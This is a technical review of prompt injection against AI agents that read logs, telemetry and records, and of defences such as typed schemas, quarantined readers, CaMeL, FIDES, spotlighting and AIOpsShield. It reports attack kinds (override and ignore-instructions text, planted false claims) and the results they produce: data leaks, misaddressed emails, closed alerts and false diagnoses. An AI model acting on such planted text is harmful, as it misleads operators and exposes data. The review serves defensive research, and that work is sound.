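The system around the models blocked every attempt. The agent had no credentials for Cypress, the chat service or the Kubernetes cluster. It could read the test run only through one controlled interface, and could post only one message, through a separate program. Mikhalev decided against filtering the failure message because a filter strict enough to remove instructions would also remove the details an engineer needs.

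The three models received the same note each time, so the 95% is a reliable estimate for that model and that note, but a much less reliable one for other notes. Mikhalev was also testing his own design, and an outside attacker might look for weaknesses he did not think of.

### When the software limits a misled model

In an earlier experiment, *Prompt Injection Evals* (Mikhalev, 2026) compared six open models with one to four billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The planted instructions were in quarterly reports, not operational records, so the rates do not transfer directly to infrastructure. The experiment is still useful because it separates the actions the models attempted from those the surrounding software allowed.

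Each model had 12 attempts at tasks with a hidden instruction. Two models acted on the instruction in six attempts each, one model in three attempts, two models in one attempt each, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B in none. With 12 attempts, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of 26%. No model succeeded in sending anything outside the company.

Two controls produced that result. The email tool's schema allowed only company addresses, and the program running the model used the schema to restrict what the model could write. IBM's smallest Granite model therefore never wrote an outside address, even when a report contained an instruction to copy in an outside auditor. When Mikhalev hid the restriction from the model, it tried to send email outside the company 37 times, and the tool server refused each attempt.

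The restriction prevented Granite from writing the target address, so it substituted similar ones inside the company, and 17 emails reached colleagues whom nobody had named. A company might prefer this to an external leak, but it would still be sending confidential material to the wrong people.

Qwen ignored every hidden instruction but still tried 18 times to send data outside, because its users had asked it to. Mikhalev argues from such cases that a company should not use a model's resistance score to decide whether to release an agent. MiniCPM, for example, would pass a 90% threshold with one failure in 12, but in that failure it tried to send the quarterly report to an outsider. The argument is persuasive for damage that a tool can block but weaker for a false summary, which reaches its reader through a channel the system has to leave open.

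### Injection rates in developers' system cards

The models in these tests are older or much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. Injection rates for the leading models come mainly from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks.

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these scores are the percentages of attacks resisted, indirect attacks succeeded nearly 300 times as often as direct ones.

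Anthropic's figures for coding agents are lower. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the text to the model's responses, succeeded 0.41% of the time. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has released two updates since Fable 5 came out in June, the latest in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

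Smaller models have improved too. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as more robust to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6, which already had the lowest hijack rate in *LogJack*.

A model's hijack rate in one setting can be a poor guide to its rate in another. According to VentureBeat's summary of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Shah also tested this model, and its hijack rate on Shah's records was 8.8%. The attacks differed, so the setting alone doesn't account for the differences between the three rates, but an operator who relied on the coding result would have expected no successful attacks through logs.

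Repeated attempts also matter, because an outsider can fill a log field again and again with almost no effort. If each attack on GPT-6 Sol had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 24 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. If they were, at 17.8% each, at least one of 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the card reports a success rate of 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Every attempt evidently failed in some scenarios. Even so, the 78.6% rate was more than four times the rate after one attempt.

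Outside benchmarks do not measure how often models act on text planted in operational records. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large public competition in indirect prompt injection, but the external data they name are emails, documents and code repositories. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but it concentrates on business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio.

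None of the system-card rates here is specific to server logs, resource tags or Kubernetes annotations. The coding tests are the closest match because coding agents also read build output and commit messages, but a single rate for coding does not show how a model handles each of these fields. An operator choosing a current model to read logs would have to test it on their own records, including harmless ones.

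## What a typed schema does and does not constrain

A low hijack rate in tests doesn't guarantee that an agent will resist text nobody has tried yet. Some designers therefore restrict what untrusted text can express, usually with a schema, which formally describes a record's fields and the values each may take. A schema can require a port number to be an integer between 1 and 65,535, or a severity to be one of four words.

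The protection a typed schema provides depends on where it is applied. Checking a record against a schema before a model reads it does not constrain the meaning of the strings the schema permits. Applying a schema to a model's answer restricts the answer's form, but the answer can still be wrong. A schema can also restrict what a model that reads untrusted text passes to an agent that has tools, which limits how much the text can influence the agent.

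### Checking a record before the model reads it

An input schema lets ordinary software reject a record with a missing field, a sentence where a number belongs, or an overlong value. As DockerDash showed, it can't reject a sentence planted in a field meant to hold text.

Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested a record with only one such opening. Their system tracks electricity demand in Germany, and a program raises or lowers generation using active inference, a statistical method for updating an explicit estimate as new readings arrive. At each step, a language model receives the program's numbers in a template and writes one sentence explaining the latest action to the operator. Each demand reading also has a text field that names its source. The attacker could write only in that field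 and could not change the numbers or see the prompt.

The researchers tried five familiar kinds of planted text on three models:

| Kind of planted text | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to reveal data from the prompt | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Role-play | Failed | Failed | Worked |
| Text aimed at the JSON structure | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Direct override | Failed | Worked | Worked |
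| Order to ignore earlier instructions | Failed | Failed | Worked |

The leaked data included the grid's assumed capacity and the program's planning horizon. Attacks on the JSON structure always failed, while the other kinds worked in seven of 12 combinations. This fits the view that the weakness is in what a valid string means rather than how software parses it.

The evidence is thin, though. The paper defines success as a majority of attempts but elsewhere mentions one trial per combination, and its heat map contradicts the table on some results. Raval and colleagues rank this as the weakest of their three findings and warn against using it to compare providers.

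They suggest replacing the open string with a list of permitted values and a length limit, recording which attacks each provider's model resists, and separating the operator's prompt from incoming data. They tested none of these fixes. A list of permitted values looks practical for this field, since an operator normally knows which feeds supply its readings, but it would not work for a commit message.

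The position of text within a valid structure also seems to matter. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests the same short reference to an unwanted tool in four parts of a JSON tool description: the tool's name, a parameter's name, a parameter's default value and the free-text description. Across 160 GitHub tasks with GPT-4o, the agent made the extra call most often when the reference was in the free-text description. The other three positions also have tighter syntax, so they leave less room for a longer instruction. The test covered only one model and one server, and developers write tool descriptions, unlike image labels, to guide a model. Still, a schema reviewer with limited time would do well to start with the fields that hold prose.

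### Restricting what the model writes

Developers can enforce a schema on the model's answer with constrained decoding. At each step, the software running the model rules out every token that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest. If the schema allows only "low", "medium", "high" and "critical", the model cannot answer with a paragraph or a shell command. But the model still picks among those four words based on its probabilities, which planted text can shift.

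*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how much a schema helps when no attack is involved. Four models took orders, either with the format described in the prompt or with a JSON schema enforcing it. The schema barely changed the share of answers with the correct meaning, which fell from 83.0% to 81.3% for the largest model and rose from 31.7% to 36.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither change was statistically significant. Llama accepted fewer unsafe orders with the schema, though (8.3%, down from 13.3%). The paper recommends that a separate program check each order against business rules before anything acts on it.

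The same limit applies when an attacker is involved. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) describes a phishing detector that validates a model's verdict against a schema and treats serious violations as possible tampering. This catches planted text that breaks the format to disable the detector, but not a page that gets the model to return "legitimate" in valid JSON. The false administrator's message in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests worked in much the same way as such a page.

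An output schema is more useful when even a wrong value does limited harm, as with the company-only email addresses in Mikhalev's experiment.

### How much a restricted value can carry

A quarantined reader is a model without tools that reads untrusted text and passes on only restricted values. The agent with tools receives those values but not the text. In the worst case, the attacker controls the reader completely and can choose any of a field's $k$ allowed values, so the field carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits.

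| Value | Number of possibilities | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Four-level severity | 4 | 2 bits |
| Kubernetes label value of 63 characters | $62^2 \times 65^{61}$ | About 379 bits |

The Kubernetes figure comes from the naming rules, which allow 65 different characters in a label value but only 62 at each end:

$$\log_2(62^2 \times 65^{61}) = 2\log_2 62 + 61\log_2 65 \approx 11.9 + 367.4 = 379.3$$

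Including values shorter than 63 characters adds only about 0.02 bits. A 63-character value can hold about ten English words joined by dashes, enough for a short instruction. A Kubernetes label is typed and validated, but it restricts an attacker far less than a severity field does.

Capacity adds up across fields and questions. A reader that returns three severities, each with four possible levels, can pass on six bits, and an agent that asks 20 yes/no questions about the same log can receive 20 bits. A list without a maximum length or an integer without a range has no upper limit on capacity. A code for "could not answer" adds a third value to a yes/no field, which raises its capacity from 1 bit to about 1.6.

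The calculation also assumes that the designer chose the allowed values in advance. If software compiles them from branch names or other text that outsiders supply, an attacker can write one of the allowed values.

### A severity that is valid and false

Suppose a company's agent handles alerts about failed logins. A quarantined reader goes through the log, including the usernames that strangers typed, and returns a severity. The operator has decided how the agent responds to each value. The agent closes a "low" alert, opens a ticket for "medium" and calls an engineer for "high". For "critical", it also disconnects the machine from the network.

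An intruder who is guessing passwords enters, as one of the usernames, a false claim that the failed logins are part of a scheduled security test. The reader treats the claim as true and returns "low". Software confirms that "low" is an allowed value, and the agent, which has received nothing else, closes the alert.

No command could have reached the agent. The intruder could not have made it delete a database, because no severity leads to that action. But the intruder wanted the alert closed, and the two bits in the severity field were enough to do that. A false "critical" would have disconnected a healthy machine instead.

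The operator can at least work out the damage beforehand by asking what would happen if each value were wrong. Free text has no fixed list of values to check this way. In this example, the operator might stop closing alerts based on the reader's output alone, or calculate the severity from the number of failures, which the usernames cannot change.

Numbers can mislead in the same way. In a separate test, Raval and colleagues raised the demand readings by 600 megawatts for ten steps without planting any text. The program's estimate drifted by as much as 490 megawatts, and none of the 30 explanations from the three models mentioned a problem. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonable observer might also have missed the drift, which was only about 0.9% of grid capacity.

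### Designs that separate reading from acting

The idea of a quarantined reader comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them and stores the quarantined model's output in variables. The privileged model can have the controller display a variable such as `$VAR2` without seeing its contents. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only when the controller can verify it, as with a category from a fixed list.

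The pattern is meant to keep the privileged model, which has the tools, from reading text an attacker could have written. Willison gave no measurements and called his solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and easy to get wrong. The pattern also leaves a gap that researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. If the reader model extracts an email address from a document, planted text can make it extract the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will use the variable with no indication that the address is wrong.

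DeepMind's system, CaMeL, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model, before seeing any data, turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, records each value's sources, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

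A user might ask an infrastructure agent to restart the service named in the latest alert. The program would fetch the alert, have the reader extract the service's name, and call the restart tool. Text planted in the alert could change the name but could not add a step to the program. The interpreter would track that the name came from untrusted text, so a policy could require an engineer's approval before the restart. CaMeL's developers claim strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft, but these depend on policies that somebody has to write and maintain.

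*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the agent plan as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Each field in a tool result can have its own label, so FIDES can show the model an image's checksum but hide the image's description, which a stranger wrote, in a variable. Once the model reads an untrusted variable, its whole context becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks actions with serious consequences.

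FIDES also ranks data types by capacity, with yes/no values lowest, choices from a list higher, and strings highest. A policy can then let an agent act on an untrusted yes/no answer but not on an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues justify this by noting that a yes/no answer gives the untrusted text at most one bit of influence. This is a good argument for protection against injected commands, but the login example shows how much harm a single false answer can do.

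FIDES's claimed guarantee is that a tool call runs only if it satisfies the policy. The guarantee covers data that flows directly into a call, but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions. It also depends on correct labels, because FIDES would trust an outsider's branch name if it arrived in an annotation labelled as trusted.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) rely on types most directly. The reader in their design can send the agent only integers, decimal numbers, yes/no values, choices from a fixed list, or short collections of these. They argue that none of these can express an instruction, so injection is impossible whichever model is used. They state that the guarantee does not cover values that are valid but false.

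Their most relevant test is an agent that fixes software bugs reported on GitHub, where anyone can write the report. The process has four stages:

1. The reader examines the report and the code. It returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number, two line numbers and one of eight roles.
2. A planning model, which has not seen the report, uses these values and a clean copy of the code to write three possible repair plans.
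3. A judge that has seen the report picks a plan and returns only its number.
4. The agent with tools receives the chosen plan and the reader's values, and writes the repair.

The category carries at most 5.7 bits and the judge's choice 1.6. The list of places carries much more. In a project with 4,096 files of up to 1,024 lines each, one entry could hold 35 bits, so 11 entries would have about the same capacity as a Kubernetes label. The entries can only point to existing code, though, while a label can spell out a sentence. The number of bits caps the attacker's influence, but the risk also depends on how the agent interprets them.

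*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) places these ideas among six general patterns. All six follow the rule that once an agent takes in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the simplest pattern, the model chooses from a fixed menu of actions and never sees the results. In another, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything, although planted text can still change what goes into those calls.

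One of their case studies is an assistant that sorts files whose names and contents an attacker may control. A separate reader examines each file and returns only a yes/no answer or a category. A hostile file can then affect only how it is sorted, though it may still end up in the wrong folder. This would also suit an agent that checks a few thousand container images one at a time.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that a summary of symptoms without open text "leaves no room for prompt injection". They make a weaker claim when a string remains, saying that an injection is unlikely to survive if a coding agent sees only method names of up to 30 characters. The size of these names supports the distinction, since a name that can contain letters, digits and underscores carries up to about 179 bits, and a programming interface usually has many names. They describe the patterns' drawbacks but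 do not measure them.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, travel, banking and messaging tasks that involve text planted to redirect it. The table compares agents with and without each design on the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and on the attacks that succeeded. *AgentSys* (2026) and *AutoDojo* (2026) are independent tests of CaMeL. The FIDES and type-separation figures come from the designers.

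| Design and test | Model | Tasks completed, without → with | Successful attacks, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, in *AgentSys* | GPT-4o mini | 64% → 30% | 31% → 0% |
| CaMeL, in *AutoDojo* | GPT-4o mini | 67% → 26% | 59% → 0% |
| CaMeL, in *AutoDojo* | GPT-5.4 mini | 77% → 53% | 6.9% → 1.8% |
| CaMeL, in *AutoDojo* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% → 28% | 50% → 0.3% |
| FIDES (average of four task groups) | GPT-4o | 84% → 50% | 152 attacks → 0 |
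| Type separation, shopping | GPT-4o | 22% → 22% | 32% → 0% |
| Type separation, calendar | GPT-4o | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Type separation, bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68% → 45% | 99% → 0% |

These results are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which credits CaMeL with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, and its results agree with the table. No attack succeeded in 629 attempts, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Part of the loss depends on how well the model plans with data it cannot see. GPT-5.4 mini kept about two thirds of its performance under CaMeL, and GPT-4o mini kept less than half.

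CaMeL's planner also needs the layout of every tool's output in advance, because it writes code to process results it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that standard tool descriptions omitted the layout, so the researchers had to add it. They consider this a modest, one-time task. The task should be easier for cloud services, which usually document their response formats.

The few successful attacks on CaMeL may not have broken its rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines the two that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document that contained the attacker's payment request. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted this as a successful attack. The policies are still essential, because when the researchers turned them off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category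 succeeded on one model.

Costa and colleagues left constrained output types out of the version of FIDES they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the 50% result does not measure the drawbacks of using them. They also marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator does not know in advance which fields attackers will use, and would have to mark many more fields or risk missing one.

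Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft have since argued, in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), that comparisons like these are unfair to the secure designs, because companies rarely let an undefended agent take serious actions without human approval. They counted the tasks an agent could finish without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, an improved version that tells the model about the policies so that it can plan around them, finished 59.1%. By this measure the restrictions save people work, but the comparison is fair only for companies that already require approvals.

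### Tasks that need free text

Costa and colleagues classify tasks by whether their steps depend on what the data contains. An agent can send the last three alerts to a colleague without reading them, but when it investigates why a service is slow, each result determines the next query. In AgentDojo, 5% of the office tasks depend on the data, compared with about 43% of the banking and messaging tasks. The share is probably higher still for an infrastructure agent that investigates incidents.

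Easy test cases can therefore make these designs look better than they are. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on simulated GitLab pages with planted text in the issues. It blocked every attack and never needed an approval, while attacks on the ordinary agent succeeded in 15% to 29% of cases. But the agent's assigned task was only to post a comment or upvote something, so it never had to understand an issue. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests agents on tasks that require them to change their plans as they learn more, and one of its three task groups uses GitHub. CaMeL completed none of the tasks on any of the four models tested, so its perfect security score there means little.

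Restricted types help with tasks that depend on data if the designer can predict what the agent needs to know. A meeting time fits into a list of slots, so the calendar agent lost nothing. A bug report often explains what the user expected, what happened instead and how to reproduce it. Jacob and colleagues attribute most of the drop from 68% to 45% to losing that explanation. They also needed considerable testing to find a workable set of fields. An operator would face the same problem with handover notes and commit messages, where the useful detail is often something nobody thought to create a field for.

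Some requests require the agent to follow instructions in the text it reads. If an engineer asks an agent to carry out the steps in a ticket, types cannot separate those steps from an injection, because the agent is supposed to follow what the ticket contains. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats such cases as a limit of this whole family of defences, since four independently built systems failed on much the same cases. For these requests, the operator has to control who can write the ticket or what the agent can do.

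### Training models to treat marked data as data

The designs above assume that an attacker can always fool the model that reads the text. Developers also try to make the model harder to fool. StruQ puts reserved markers around untrusted text and trains the model to ignore any instructions in that text. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that ignores the planted instruction. A related approach, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to rank its developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a tool's result.

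None of these methods provides a guarantee. Kolluri and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. The attacks defeated a combination of StruQ and the instruction hierarchy in every case and got past 12 other defences about as easily.

Recent models nevertheless resist prompt injection far better than older ones. *AutoDojo*, published in June 2026, tested five models with no added defence, using a fixed set of attacks and new ones it generated. The fixed attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 22.6% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, 6.9% on GPT-5.4 mini and 0.3% on Claude Haiku 4.5. The generated attacks raised Claude's rate to 1.8%, so a fixed set can make a resistant model look safer than it is. Developers do not publish enough about their training to show how much of the improvement comes from learning to respect markers.

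On this benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 alone was about as secure as GPT-5.4 mini inside CaMeL and completed 70% of its tasks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.4 mini. An operator might reasonably choose the better-trained model for an agent that only diagnoses faults. The difference between a low attack success rate and a firm limit matters more for an agent that can delete a database, because an attacker can keep trying.

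Training on marked text also does not address false diagnoses like those in Pasquini and colleagues' tests, which a model can treat as facts rather than instructions.

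## Sanitising fields while keeping what the agent needs

An operator can also change untrusted text before any model reads it. Web developers have long sanitised input by removing or escaping characters that a database or browser might treat as code. There is no fixed list of characters that are dangerous to a language model, so a sanitiser for an agent has to remove or alter much more, including text the agent may need. The table compares the main methods.

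| Method | What the agent still gets | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the field | The rest of the record | The agent cannot answer questions about the field |
| Validating against a pattern | Values that fit the pattern | Rejects unusual genuine values and accepts harmful text that fits |
| Replacing values with placeholders | The rest of the record, and which values repeat | Can hide the value that caused a fault, and misses fields nobody identified |
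| Escaping or marking the text | All of the text | The model may still follow or believe it |
| Removing suspicious sentences | The remaining sentences | Misses well-disguised text |
| Summarising | The main points in new words | The summary can repeat a planted claim |

The right choice depends on the agent's task as well as the field. In the first example, the image labels are a description, "Web application", and a version, "1.0". An agent that looks for outdated images needs only the version, so software can drop the description and require the version to contain only digits and dots. An agent that explains what an image is for needs the description.

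Shortening a field is a milder option. PointGuard AI, an AI security company, describes a patch to OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. OpenClaw had copied header values from incoming connections into its logs without filtering them. Versions 2026.2.13 and later clean or shorten these values. This loses little useful information, because an engineer seldom needs a very long browser name, but a short value can still mislead.

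Validation can hinder fault diagnosis, because a value that breaks the expected pattern may be what the engineer is looking for.

### Marking text and leaving it in place

Marking untrusted text loses the least information. In 2024, Microsoft researchers proposed spotlighting, which alters the text so that a model can recognise it as untrusted. One version puts delimiters around the text, another inserts a special character between the words, and a third encodes the whole text. The system prompt explains the alteration and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text. The researchers reported that the attack success rate fell from more than 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

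Those tests used fixed attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested spotlighting and other defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time. Marking still adds little enough overhead to use as one layer of protection, but the original figure doesn't show how well it works against a determined attacker.

Pandey and Bhujang tested simpler markers on security logs with GPT-4o mini. They put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. Two further defences kept the tags. One added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases, and the other added a fixed set of possible answers. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over four styles of planted text.

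| Defence | Labelling an entry | Summarising it | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Tags | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Tags and phrase filter | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Tags and fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. When the model labelled entries, tags reduced the success rate of the false administrator's message from 68% to 15%, compared with 22% for the phrase filter and 33% for fixed answers. When the model wrote summaries, tags reduced the success rate of text imitating the end of the log only from 96% to 75%, while the phrase filter reduced it to 27%. Each rate comes from 120 malicious entries, so differences of less than about nine percentage points could be due to chance. The rates also don't measure how much each defence worsened the model's handling of harmless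 entries.

Combining several defences can work better. Karanjai and colleagues filtered the input, strengthened the prompt and checked the output, which together reduced successful attacks on log analysis by 90.4%, though 8.4% of attacks still succeeded. These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from filtering the input.

### Why escaping is not enough

Escaping adds a character that makes a parser treat the next one as ordinary text, but a language model may not follow this rule. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested planted text that imitates the structure of a record. If the attack works, the model mistakes part of a stranger's comment for a separate field, such as the name of the comment's author.

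The tests covered six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the data included GitHub issues and comments. On JSON records, the attacks succeeded in 31–43% of cases despite correct escaping. Removing every character that might look like structure reduced this to 0–3%. But it also lowered the share of correct answers on clean records from 81–85% to 68–72%, because real web addresses and file paths contain some of the same characters.

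Choi and colleagues also tried adding a random six-character suffix to the name of each genuine field and telling the model to trust only names with that suffix. An attacker cannot predict the suffix. Attack success again fell to 3% or less. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point for the OpenAI and Google models but fell by five to seven points for the two Claude models.

The suffixes worked less well in a fuller test on AgentDojo. They reduced the success rate of attacks on a GPT-5.2 agent from 49.1% to 28.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. The remaining attacks added a false item to a list, such as an extra bank transaction, and the agent processed the whole list without checking the field names.

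Ordinary planted instructions succeeded against the same undefended agent only 0.2% of the time. This is further evidence that newer models have become much better at rejecting planted instructions than at rejecting planted claims.

### How AIOpsShield finds outsiders' text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built against false diagnoses, replaces outsiders' text without judging whether it is hostile. Before the agent goes into service, a setup phase works out where outsiders' text can appear:

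1. A crawler records the parts of the application that accept input, such as forms and programming interfaces. The operator can add any that the crawler missed.
2. Another program sends requests to each of these entry points, using a unique string, called a canary, as the input.
3. AIOpsShield collects the application's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the canary, including versions with different capitalisation or encoding.
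4. For each entry that contains the canary, AIOpsShield creates a template that separates the fixed wording from the values that change. For JSON, the template is a schema. For a looser log line, a language model writes a regular expression, which is a text pattern that ordinary software can match.
5. The language model gives each value a descriptive name, such as "timestamp" or "username". AIOpsShield marks the values that contained the canary as untrusted.

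A pattern that matches a simple canary might fail on unusual punctuation. AIOpsShield therefore replaces the canary with five random strings drawn from all printable characters, and requires one pattern to match all five versions. If the pattern fails, the language model receives an error message and tries again. Pasquini and colleagues still recommend that a person check the patterns.

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel reservation system and 132 for the astronomy shop. An outsider cannot influence the templates, because the telemetry used to make them contains only the operator's own test input.

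### What the agent reads instead

Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield intercepts telemetry and command output before the agent reads them. When an entry matches a template, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a label and a number, such as "User#12", and leaves the rest unchanged. The original entry stays in storage, where engineers can still read it.

A given value receives the same placeholder in every record and every run. The agent can still tell whether a thousand failed logins used one username or a thousand, and can connect a failed login to a later error involving the same name. But it can't see that two values are similar, so two misspellings of one username appear as unrelated placeholders.

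When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks on the three applications with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, compared with 90% without it. The test's design partly explains this result, because AIOpsShield's setup used an adapted version of the attack tool's crawler and request program and was therefore likely to find the same entry points. The test is weak evidence of how well AIOpsShield would stop an attacker who finds an entry point that the setup missed.

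In that case, no template would match the planted text, so it could reach the agent unchanged. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely after a thorough setup, since the defender can read the application's source code and an outsider usually cannot. This advantage also depends on keeping the templates current, because a software update can add a new log message. Some telemetry may have no regular structure for a template to capture.

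AIOpsShield also covers only what outsiders submit through the application. It does not protect an agent from malicious tools or other poisoned sources, so an image label written by a stranger would need a separate defence.

### Testing whether users' text matters

AIOpsShield is useful only if an agent can diagnose faults without reading what users typed. In *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, an article for RSAC, Koetzle and Pasquini acknowledge that this is not obviously possible, but cite tests in which agents performed almost identically with and without AIOpsShield.

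In those tests, a Flash agent running on GPT-4.1 attempted 12 AIOpsLab tasks three times each, with no attack. It succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. AIOpsLab has more than 40 scenarios, but these 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrongly configured network port. Both faults are in the system's own settings, so hiding visitors' text should make little difference. The agent failed five of the tasks every time without AIOpsShield, so only the other seven could have shown a drop in performance. The results support the premise for configuration faults but provide almost no evidence about faults that begin with a user's input.

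### One harmless placeholder and one that hides the fault

Two invented log entries show the difference. Suppose a hotel's booking service can't reach its database. The first line below is the original entry, and the second is what the agent reads:

```text
error: cannot load bookings for user "maria.k": bookings-db:27017 refused connection
error: cannot load bookings for user "Username#12": bookings-db:27017 refused connection
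```

The agent loses nothing important. The database's address and the refused connection point to the cause, and both come from the hotel's own software. If the same error appears for Username#13 and Username#14, the agent can also infer that the fault affects more than one customer.

Now suppose the hotel releases a new version of its website with a bug. The page requests a customer's account before it has the account number, and sends the word "undefined" instead:

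```text
error: no account with ID "undefined"
error: no account with ID "Account_ID#31"
```

Many engineers would recognise "undefined" as the value that JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, gives to something missing. They would look for a bug in the website. The agent sees hundreds of errors that seem to involve one account, so it might suspect that someone deleted the account or that one visitor keeps requesting it. The consistent numbering makes this wrong explanation more plausible because it gives every affected customer the same placeholder.

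Ordinary software might remedy this by describing the hidden value to the agent. For example, it could report that Account_ID#31 contains nine letters where the system expects digits. This would suggest malformed input without showing the agent any of the outsider's words, but a developer would have to decide in advance which properties to report. The AIOpsShield experiments did not test this approach. Alternatively, the agent could ask an engineer to look at the original entry, though this would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

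How much this problem matters depends on how many of an operator's incidents start with bad input. An operator could estimate this by checking how often engineers working on past incidents needed a value that AIOpsShield would have hidden.

### Fields from the provider and fields from the client

AIOpsShield finds outsiders' text by experiment, but in a cloud provider's activity records the source of each field may already be known. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* uses this knowledge to investigate activity on a decoy, a storage bucket that no legitimate user has a reason to open. The design divides the fields of each AWS record into two groups:

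| Source | Fields |
|---|---|
| Provider-derived | Time, source address, access key identifier, account identity, bucket, action, error code |
| Client-supplied | Name of the requested file, name of the browser or program |

AWS sets the provider-derived fields from the authenticated request and copies the client-supplied fields unchanged. An intruder can influence the provider-derived fields, for example by choosing an action or connecting from a different address, but cannot write a sentence in them.

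The system groups records into sessions by source address, access key, identity and bucket, and starts a new session after a gap of more than 15 minutes. An intruder therefore cannot change the grouping by choosing a particular file name. The full proposal has four further protections:

- Software shortens and escapes client-supplied values when they arrive.
- Programs that compare records use only hashes of those values, which are codes computed from the text.
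- The prompt puts the values in a marked region and tells the model to treat it as data.
- The final report escapes the values again so that they cannot alter its layout.

The prototype implements only the grouping. It fully reconstructed nine of ten test intrusions, but none involved planted text, so the results do not show whether the division protects against injection.

Unlike AIOpsShield, the proposal requires a crafted file name to appear word for word in the final report, because "suppressing evidence is its own failure". An agent that repairs a service can often work without text from outsiders, but an agent that investigates an intrusion may need to show an analyst exactly what the intruder wrote. Placeholders would therefore cause more problems in security work unless software restored the original values for the analyst.

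The division also relies on knowing where each value came from, which is easier for AWS activity records than for a Kubernetes annotation that a build tool filled in.

### Keeping outside strings in separate storage

He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, propose that programs write telemetry as typed records instead of sentences. A record could show, for example, that the "payments" service changed from ready to degraded, with one of three copies running, because of repeated crashes. Variable text, such as an error trace or the body of a web request, would go into separate storage, and the main record would contain only a reference to it, with its type, length and checksum.

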